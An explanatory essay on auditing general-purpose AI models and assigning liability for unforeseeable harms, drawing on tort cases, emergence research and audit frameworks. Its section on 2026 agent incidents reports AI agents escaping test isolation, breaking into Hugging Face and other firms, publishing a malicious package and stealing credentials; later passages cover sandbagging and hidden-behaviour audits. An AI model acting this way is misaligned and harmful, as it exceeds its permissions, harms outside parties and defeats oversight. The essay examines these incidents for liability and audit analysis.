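# Who should audit general-purpose AI models for harms nobody can foresee, and which liability rules would assign that duty

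## The actors, the harm and the legal terms

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks, including some its developer did not plan for. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One such model can draft a contract, write software and tell a child a bedtime story, and its developer learns of many of these uses only after release. Nobody could have foreseen some of the harms that follow. The questions for law and policy are who should look for such harms and who should pay when one occurs.

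General-purpose models get their breadth from the way developers build them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a model as a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs using a vast array of numbers called weights. The developer starts with more or less random weights, gives the model the beginning of a sentence, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. After enough rounds, over much of the text on the internet, the model predicts text well but can do nothing else. Further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning), then turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that plans and carries out tasks on a computer. The developer doesn't start from a particular task and choose data to fit it, as the builders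 of a model that scores loan applications do.

### From training to harm

One example of the chain is Kumma, a teddy bear that the Singapore company FoloToy sold for $99 and that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to talk to children. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that the bear explained how to find and light matches and, when the group's researchers prompted it, talked in depth about sex, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

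OpenAI is the developer, the company that trains the model and first releases or uses it. A developer knows more than anyone else about the model's training and the failures found in testing. How it releases the model determines what it can change. Under closed release, customers reach the model only through the developer's own website or programming interface, so the developer can watch for suspicious use, retrain the model and cut a customer off. OpenAI cut FoloToy off, citing a policy that forbids using its services to endanger or sexualise minors, as reported in The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. But AFP found the bear still for sale on FoloToy's website, now running on a chatbot from a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance.

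Under open release, the developer posts the model's weights on the internet and cannot later revoke access. Anyone can download the model, copy it and, with modest technical skill, train its safeguards away. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer can neither monitor nor correct the copies.

The press reports on Kumma mention no modifier, but many chains have one. A modifier is a firm or person who changes a released model, for example by fine-tuning it on medical records. Modifiers know what they changed and why. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) observes that they may not know how the original developer built the model, and that the developer may not know they exist.

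FoloToy is the deployer, the firm that puts the model to work in its own product. It knew that the listener would be a child. It could choose which model to use and withdraw the toy, and deployers can usually also write the standing instructions that steer a model's answers. It could not see into GPT-4o's training. (The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently. It calls the developer the "provider" of the model, and a company like FoloToy, which builds a model into an application with a specific purpose, would probably be the provider of an AI system. The Act keeps "deployer" for whoever uses a system under their own authority, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out.)

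The next actor is the user, in this case the child, who knows what the conversation is about and can end it, but knows nothing of the model's weaknesses. Suppose the child finds the matches and starts a fire that spreads to the house next door. The neighbour is an injured third party, someone outside the chain who could change nothing in it and sees only the damage.

The chain can be as short as a developer and a victim. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, brought against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that in July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI was still testing the models internally, so there was no modifier, deployer or outside user. KQED reported that Hugging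 Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI noticed it.

Around the chain stand parties who neither build nor use the model:

- An auditor carries out a structured check of a model, system or company against stated claims or standards, and ends with a conclusion others can rely on. Auditors see what the company or the law lets them see. They can change nothing in the model themselves. An auditor is independent if it is neither part of the audited company nor under its control.
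- An insurer takes on part of the cost of harm in return for a premium. It sees what the applicant discloses and what past claims have cost, and it can raise the price, attach conditions or refuse cover.
- A regulator is a public body that sees what the law entitles it to demand. Depending on its powers it can fine a company, order changes or keep a product off the market.

Real supply chains are much messier than the bear's. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The count excludes private deals. Many firms have several roles. OpenAI is a research laboratory that also supplies models to others and deploys its own chatbot. The labels therefore describe what a company is doing in a given case, and a different label may apply to the same company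 in another.

None of these parties sees the whole system. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why risks stay hidden from the firm at the end of the chain. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when the components are combined. Kumma looks like an example of the third. Explaining how to light a match is harmless when an adult asks, but it became dangerous when FoloToy put the same ability inside a soft toy. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, concludes that deployers need information from further up the chain and a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. In Kumma's case, a consumer group independent of both companies reported the problem.

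### Rules before harm and rules after it

Law can act on this chain before or after someone is hurt. Rules that apply before (*ex ante*) can require a company to obtain a licence before release, undergo an audit, or report risks or near misses. Liability applies afterwards (*ex post*). It makes a party pay for the harm, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make that party more careful beforehand.

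Rules of the first kind can prevent an injury altogether, which matters most where the harm would be too large for any company to compensate. Their weakness is that somebody must decide in advance what to check or report, and may leave out a great deal. For example, US securities law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 recorded AI incidents with the filings that the responsible companies made before and after each one, sorting both into 24 types of risk. In half the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to, for example, the information ecosystem or democratic processes.

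These figures do not show that the companies failed to foresee the harms, because the rule covers danger to investors and counts harm to outsiders only so far as it becomes a cost to the company. Companies report what a reporting duty covers, which is a problem when the aim is to find harms that nobody has thought to ask about.

Liability rules don't require anyone to list possible harms in advance, since the court starts from what went wrong. But the victim must know whom to sue and be able to prove the case. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that people whom an AI system has turned down for a job or a loan may never learn that such a system was involved. The same document explains that audit rules and liability rules can support each other, because audits and disclosures give injured people the evidence they need to bring a claim.

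Ramakrishnan would keep both tort liability and regulation. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, applies to a new technology before any legislature has acted, and it remains a backstop if regulators lack expertise or fall under the industry's influence. But he thinks liability alone is inadequate for the most powerful models, partly because it can discourage developers from investigating their own risks. He calls for public bodies or neutral experts with the power to check that developers are investigating those risks.

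### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Liability comes in several forms, and an example can show how they differ. A dog gets through its owner's fence and damages a neighbor's car.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The owner pays if he left the gate open or ignored a rotten board, but probably not if he kept the fence sound and the gate shut. The duty does not depend on a contract. Lawfare says a person or company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

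Under strict liability, a person is liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* uses the example of a dog that damages a car. The dog's owner has to pay however well he built his fence, and the car's owner only has to show that the dog did the damage.

Product liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defect in a product. If the dog escaped because a badly cast gate latch snapped, the latch's manufacturer may have to pay the neighbour, even though the two had no dealings with each other. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* calls the field a mixture of tort and contract law. Product liability overlaps with the other two forms because some of its rules are strict and others depend on whether the maker took care.

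Of the three, only negligence clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and service providers are liable only for negligence. In the European Union, by contrast, the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

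### What a missing purpose does to both kinds of rule

To audit a model that scores loan applications, an evaluator sets aside past loans whose outcome is known, runs the model on them and counts the mistakes. According to Wang and colleagues, this works because the test has an obvious target, the range of inputs is limited, and a second evaluator can repeat it and get the same result. Tests of general-purpose models lack these properties. Evaluators instead measure broad abilities such as reasoning or language understanding, and scores on those are often poor predictors of how the model will do at a particular job once a deployer has adapted it.

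Even the developer often cannot bring out everything a model can do before release, because a little fine-tuning or some added software can also greatly improve its performance later.

Wang and colleagues therefore doubt laws that rest on testing before release, such as California's S.B. 1047, a vetoed bill that would have made developers assess whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm before offering it to the public. Their objection is strong for harms like Kumma's, which depend entirely on the setting, but weaker for dangers that come from what the model can do for anyone who asks. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It could find this without knowing which product the model would end up in, so an audit of the model alone can apparently find some harms. Wang and colleagues do accept rules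 aimed at the technology itself where the risk is severe and no other approach is practical.

Courts also lack a fixed purpose to judge a general-purpose model against. Negligence depends on which risks a reasonable developer would have anticipated, and a product defect claim depends, roughly, on whether the product was as safe as it should have been for its use. For a latch, the intended use largely answers these questions. The developer of a model with thousands of uses can say that it never had the one at issue in mind. Courts have tended to accept that answer from makers of general tools. They do not, for example, hold a telephone manufacturer liable for crimes that people plan by phone. The comparison is limited because a telephone does not compose the advice it carries. Wang and colleagues themselves reject a general exemption for developers, who keep access to the core of the system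 and control over what they release.

Courts have not settled how far a developer can avoid liability by arguing that it could not have foreseen a harm. California, as plaintiff, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Whether a court finds a harm foreseeable depends largely on how broadly it describes that harm.

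### Who looks and who pays

Finding harm and paying for it require different things, so the two jobs need not both go to the developer. Finding harm requires access to the model, technical skill and some idea of how people will use it, while paying requires money and a legal reason for that party to bear the loss. PIRG found Kumma's fault but owed nobody compensation, since it had made neither the model nor the toy. If there had been a fire, the neighbour would have sought compensation from FoloToy or OpenAI. An insurer, by contrast, may pay for harm from a model it has never examined.

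One of NTIA's open questions is whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits to the public as well as to the clients who hire them. In comments to the agency, The Future Society objected to placing all the liability on outside auditors, because that would assume they can detect novel risks. It preferred to share liability among developers, deployers and auditors.

A legislature can require an audit without changing who is liable for harm, or it can assign liability and leave the liable party to arrange the audit. The second approach works only if that party can audit the model itself or hire someone who can. That is a reasonable assumption for a developer testing its own model. But a small toymaker could be liable for everything its talking bear says and still be unable to make OpenAI open GPT-4o to an auditor.

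## What makes a harm unpredictable, and when the law still calls it foreseeable

An engineer would call a harm unpredictable if nobody could have said beforehand that it would happen. Courts use a looser test and call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated harm of that kind, even if the exact way it happened was a surprise. A company can therefore be liable for a harm that surprised the people who built its model.

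### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) explains the engineering side of the problem, starting with what developers can predict. They can predict a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts text. If a developer increases model size, training data and computing power in step, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, with every tenfold increase cutting it by roughly the same percentage. A company can therefore estimate its next model's average performance before paying to train it.

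A model's average performance across tasks is a poor guide to its performance on any one task. GPT-3 came in several sizes, measured in parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and rose to 80% with 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

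Users are another source of surprise, since they can type anything. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right prompts would get it to discuss any topic. Models can also respond in unexpected ways. When researchers asked an assistant to say something offensive, it instead listed embarrassing failures by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong.

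To show how a harmful ability can go unnoticed, the researchers tested Anthropic's models on predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, a task they thought no language model should do. They gave the models short descriptions of defendants, based on records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program built to score this risk. False positives were defendants who were predicted to reoffend but did not. With race in the prompt, the model's false-positive rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Without race in the prompt, the model's ratio fell to 1.5.

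Both systems were poor predictors, and the researchers warn that datasets of this sort contain errors and biases, so the figures don't show how either would perform in a courtroom. But the models had not been deliberately taught this task, and Anthropic would not have known about the skill, or the racial bias that came with it, if nobody had tested them on it.

Among other remedies, Ganguli and colleagues wanted governments to support an ecosystem for auditing both the models and how companies develop them, but they did not say who should run it.

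### Whether the jumps are real

Other researchers soon disputed whether abilities jump at all. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many jumps come from how researchers score the test. An addition usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If the answer has four digits and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability *p*⁴. As *p* rises through the hypothetical values 30%, 53% and 95%, the score goes from under 1% to 8% to 81%, which is close to what GPT-3 did. The underlying skill improves steadily, but all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look sudden. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the scores improved gradually.

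This doesn't account for every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their loss drops below a threshold, even when scoring gives partial credit. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters to a victim, because a model that almost breaks into a server does no damage. Its developer may therefore see no harm until the model can complete the break-in.

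If the underlying skills do grow smoothly, developers can forecast some of them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted curves to the scores of about 100 public models and could predict from the weaker models how stronger ones would perform, including on some supposedly sudden abilities. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models directly on a task and used the results to predict whether a model with up to four times the computing power could do it without such training. Both methods need a test for the ability, so developers can use them to estimate when a model will learn to do something only if somebody has already thought of it.

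### Unknown instances, unknown uses and unknown abilities

People who call an AI harm unpredictable may mean at least three different things:

- A known kind of harm in an unknown instance. Developers know that chatbots make things up. They can't say which user will get a wrong drug dose, or when.
- An unknown use of a known ability. GPT-4o could obviously explain how to light a match, but OpenAI may never have pictured Kumma. The players of AI Dungeon also found a new route to abilities that GPT-3 was known to have.
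- An unknown ability. Before Ganguli and colleagues ran the recidivism test, nobody knew whether their models could do the task at all.

Unknown instances are the easiest to deal with. A developer can measure how often a model makes things up and estimate how many wrong answers a million users will get, much as a motor insurer can estimate next year's crashes without knowing who will have them. Unknown uses are harder because the developer has to guess what other people will do with its model, though it can learn a lot by monitoring use after release.

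Unknown abilities seem to be a developer's best excuse, but an ability may be unknown because no available method would have revealed it or just because nobody looked. Any developer with a large model could have run the recidivism test, which used records that journalists had already collected and prompts from an earlier experiment on human volunteers. Why an ability was unknown matters in court, because negligence law generally holds a company to what it should have known as well as what it did know.

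### What judges mean by foreseeable

In negligence law, foreseeability helps determine who a company owes a duty of care to and which harms it must pay for. Courts still reason from the leading cases, which involve fireworks, oil and paraffin.

On one view, the law requires the victim to be foreseeable. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged a parcel from his arms. It held fireworks, though nothing about its appearance showed this. They exploded, and some scales further along the platform fell and injured Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Judge Cardozo, for the majority, reasoned that the guards may have been careless towards the man, but that no reasonable person would have foreseen danger to someone standing where she stood. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone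 owes a duty of care to the world at large and that courts should limit liability by asking how closely the harm was connected to the careless act. American courts have since drawn on both opinions.

The kind of harm must also be foreseeable. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* (1961), an Australian case decided on appeal by the Privy Council in London, a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted under a wharf. Two days later, welding sparks ignited the oil and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The operator could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but the Privy Council held that this did not make it liable for the fire.

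A defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of accident even if the exact course of events was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in, and one of the lamps fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning one of the boys, aged eight. The House of Lords held the employer liable even though nobody would have expected an explosion, because a child burning himself on a lamp was the sort of accident to expect.

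A year after *Hughes*, the English Court of Appeal described the kind of harm more narrowly. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), workmen let a cover slip into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A chemical reaction that nobody had known about made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. He argued that burns from a splash were foreseeable, so burns from an eruption should count too. The court disagreed and treated the eruption as a different danger. That is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, which treated an exploding lamp as a variation on the danger of a hot lamp.

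What a defendant should have known also matters, and it can change the result for the same accident. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), the owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire sued with different evidence. This time the Privy Council concluded that the Wagon Mound's engineer should have known of a small risk of fire. The owners won because a reasonable person does not ignore a small risk of serious harm that would be easy to prevent.

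OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, whose courts lean towards the broad description, at least at the start of a case. In *Cabral v Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the state's Supreme Court held that judges deciding whether a duty exists should ask whether a general category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause the general kind of harm. Judges leave the particulars to the jury.

### The agent incidents of 2026

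In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models acted against organisations that had no part in the companies' work. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the two companies.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face and explained that the models had been trying to get the answers to a test. A week later it added that the models had also used other people's accounts on four online services. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named another victim, a customer of the cloud company Modal whose application an agent had taken over. At Hugging Face, agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

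The August account also describes what OpenAI's staff knew. In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. In early July, agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team fixed some of the weaknesses, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know that agents had been communicating with each other or understand what that meant. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

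OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. In the most serious incident, a model reached a company's database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials the model then took. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

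Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. A fourth incident, which came to light later, fits the explanation less well. SecurityWeek reported that the model never reasoned that it was in a simulation, and that it mentioned possible harm to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning.

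More cases followed in the autumn:

- Agents took over a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed this before Reuters reported it, according to MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.
- OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, add that the company would not say when.
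- OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in September, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported, and four in October that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those four "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.
- An Anthropic agent started several US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports that the applications were incomplete and never processed, and that the police tip ended up as spam.

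By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Many of these incidents probably did little damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers cases on government websites, describes their real-world impact as "minimal".

### Does unpredictability let everyone off?

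A developer facing a claim over one of these incidents might argue as follows:

1. Nobody could have predicted what the agents did.
2. If nobody could have predicted it, it was not foreseeable in law.
3. A developer has to pay only for foreseeable harm.
4. If the developer does not have to pay, nobody does.

OpenAI has the strongest claim that literally nobody could have predicted the events. Its models used previously unknown flaws, and the company had tested the isolated environment beforehand. Nobody could have predicted in June that agents would enter Hugging Face in the second week of July. Anthropic's claim is weaker. It says that checking every route to the internet before its tests began, and watching the logs as they ran, would have helped to expose the open connection sooner. But OpenAI also had a monitoring system that it did not run on its tests, and it calculates that the version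 it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

A harm that nobody predicted is not necessarily unforeseeable in law. Under *Hughes*, the claimant needs to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, which here is an AI model breaking into somebody else's computers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could do that, with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. It ran the tests in isolation, and an obvious reason to do so is to keep the models away from real targets. The cause was also familiar. OpenAI itself says that AI systems have long found unintended ways to score well on a task, and cites a game-playing agent from about ten years ago.

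Others had also foreseen the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had taken unauthorised actions in tests, such as sending emails, according to Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that a draft US House bill on shutting down dangerous models is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

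A broad description of the harm seems more likely to prevail, especially in California, because isolation was meant to prevent the harm that occurred, even if nothing like the incident had happened before. OpenAI could answer that this was more like the erupting vat. It called the incident "unprecedented", and a court might accept that large numbers of agents pooling their work across separate tests was a new kind of danger.

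In the odder cases, foreseeability depends even more on how the harm is described. No reasonable person would have foreseen an AI agent sending the Philadelphia police a false murder tip. But Anthropic describes one group of its cases as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and that is easy to foresee for an agent with internet access.

Under Cardozo's approach in *Palsgraf*, victims are foreseeable if they were within range of the danger. Anyone who installs software from a public registry is within range of a malicious package there, so an attack that can reach the open internet has an enormous number of foreseeable victims. The developers could argue that the security company was not a foreseeable victim because Claude did not know it existed when it published the package, but a court would judge the developer's foresight, not the model's.

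A court should judge each incident by what the company knew or should have known on the day it happened. After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein described the risk as "no longer hypothetical", and any developer that runs such tests carelessly from then on will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Companies found some of the cases they disclosed in the autumn by searching old logs. Those incidents happened before the July announcements, so the announcements cannot count against the companies. For the July incident, however, a court can hold against OpenAI what its staff saw in late May.

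Under negligence, developers are generally liable only for foreseeable harm. Strict liability extends further, although courts usually still limit it to the kinds of harm that made the activity dangerous. Product liability has a limit similar to foreseeability, the development-risk defence, which excuses defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of knowledge at the time.

If the developer does not have to pay, another party still might. Irregular provided the environment in which Claude reached real companies, and a court could consider separately what Irregular should have foreseen. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two of its outside testing partners had seen model activity go beyond the intended limits. Victims may still go uncompensated for other reasons. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several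 members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

A victim who defeats the argument must still prove negligence, which means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss for which the law gives compensation. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence. They also generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of carelessness, so the safeguards that OpenAI added in August would help a claimant less than the warnings it had in May.

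Both companies in these incidents knew that their models could attack computers, so none of the incidents tests the argument where it is strongest, which is when harm comes from an ability that nobody had looked for. Developers have known since at least 2022 that large models have hidden abilities, but that does not make every harm from one foreseeable. The maker of almost any new technology knows that something may go wrong, and *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* requires the particular kind of harm to be foreseeable. A claimant could better argue that a developer who expects surprises should search for them before release and watch for them afterwards. The dispute would then be about which tests a careful developer would have run. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues found no standards for deploying such models safely, which would have made it hard for a court to say what the developer had missed.

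## What an audit can and cannot find

A court needs some idea of what a proper search would have found before it can blame a developer for missing a harm. Audits are the most formal kind of search, and they work much better for harms that somebody has already described.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

An audit starts from a stated claim or standard. If a developer claims that its filters block requests for bomb-making instructions, for example, an auditor gathers evidence and reports, with reasons, whether others can rely on that claim. People often use the word for other activities that overlap with auditing:

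- A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how many programming problems it solves. The score alone doesn't settle whether the model is safe enough to release.
- In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a failure may only mean that the testers tried the wrong things.
- Certification is a formal declaration that something meets a standard. An audit can support it, but only if the standard exists beforehand, as Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, point out.
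- Continuous monitoring tracks a system over time, so that somebody notices when it changes or starts to misbehave.

Mökander and colleagues also separate compliance audits from risk audits. A compliance auditor compares a system with fixed rules, while a risk auditor asks open-ended questions about how it works and what could go wrong. They argue that compliance audits alone are inadequate for language models because standards are immature and the models have too many uses. Compliance audits are also poorly suited to finding unforeseen harms, because a checklist contains only what somebody has thought of.

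### The company, the model and the application

Mökander and colleagues propose audits at three layers, each of which can reach different harms.

A governance auditor examines how the developer makes decisions, who is responsible for what, and how staff document training and testing. The auditor needs access to premises, internal documents and employees. A governance audit will seldom uncover a particular dangerous ability, but it may show why a company would fail to notice one. At OpenAI, an auditor who interviewed both the team that saw the early signs in May and the leaders who handled the July outage might have realised that warnings were not reaching the people who needed them.

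A model auditor tests the model itself before release. The proposed audit covers at least the model's performance, its reaction to unexpected inputs, its truthfulness and how easily someone could extract its training data. The auditor needs the same access to the model and its training data as the developer has. Such an audit suits known types of failure whose individual instances are unpredictable, because the auditor can estimate how often they happen. It can also uncover an unknown ability, but only if the auditor thinks to try a task that reveals it. Good scores may not carry over to other subjects. A model that does well on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test with 817 questions in 38 subject areas, may still be unreliable in a specialised field.

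An application auditor examines whether a product built on the model has a lawful purpose, whether it fits the uses the developer intended, and how it affects people before and after release. Often the auditor needs only the product and public information. This layer is the most likely to catch an unforeseen use. PIRG's test of the Kumma bear came close to an application audit, and it required little more than the toy and some idea of what to ask it. Someone auditing GPT-4o without knowing about the toy would have had no reason to object to an explanation of how to light a match.

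Mökander and colleagues would require only governance and model audits and use application audits selectively, so a small toymaker's application might never be audited. Nobody can audit an application they don't know about, such as a private tool that someone builds on a downloaded model.

Some harms fall outside all three layers of auditing. A model that puts translators out of work may be doing exactly what its developer intended, and Mökander and colleagues would leave that problem to social and political reform. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) adds that some effects may be undetectable before release and hard to trace to any one system afterwards.

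An auditor can also be right about one part of a company and wrong about the danger the company poses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error. An auditor can make this error by examining the best-known product and overlooking riskier systems elsewhere in the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and in internal testing, so even a flawless audit of ChatGPT would have missed them. An auditor can also make it by assuming that components that are safe separately stay safe when connected. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and the models it never releases.

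### What access adds

An auditor needs at least black-box access, the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as a minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) objects that a model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses.

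Queries can be enough to find flaws in a narrow model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts such as age and blood pressure, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not told about the flaws, audited each copy three times using only queries and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits.

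The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. The researchers could check 1,089 of the problem reports from all the audits, including those of clean models, and 60% failed, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. Flaws are much easier to find when the auditor knows what to look for. A simple script that Liu and Yang had written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24.

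General-purpose models are harder to audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing methods on 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or altered the audited model's internal activity scored below 58%.

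Access to a model's internals therefore improves an audit only if the auditor has good tools and can use them. The investigator in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. But it had the information that every model was hiding something, which a real auditor would not have.

Access to the weights is more clearly useful when the auditor may also retrain the model. Casper and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show, and what someone who modifies it after release might bring out. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that auditors could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities, but that training the models brought out their full performance.

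An auditor with access to training records and internal test results can check whether the model saw the test questions during training, trace a bias to a particular dataset, or focus on areas where the developer's own testers found problems. Interviews with staff can show whether they follow the written procedures.

How a developer releases a model limits what outsiders can do without the developer's cooperation. Solaiman notes that a model kept on the developer's own servers may let outsiders do little more than query it, while downloadable weights permit much deeper research. But a developer can publish the weights and still withhold the training data. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

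### Four levels of assurance

Auditors get very different amounts of access, so readers need to know how far to trust each audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most advanced models and keep the weights private.

| Level | What the auditor gets | A conclusion this could support | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between policy and practice; anything the company conceals |
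| 2, moderate | A partial view of the models' internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff interviews, over months | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure this time | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | All weights, training data, relevant records and staff, with continuous monitoring over several years | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
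| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams, continuously | The company has kept to an agreed restriction, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor relies largely on what the company says about its internal practices. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, but still assumes that the company isn't actively lying. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their rough guess is that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

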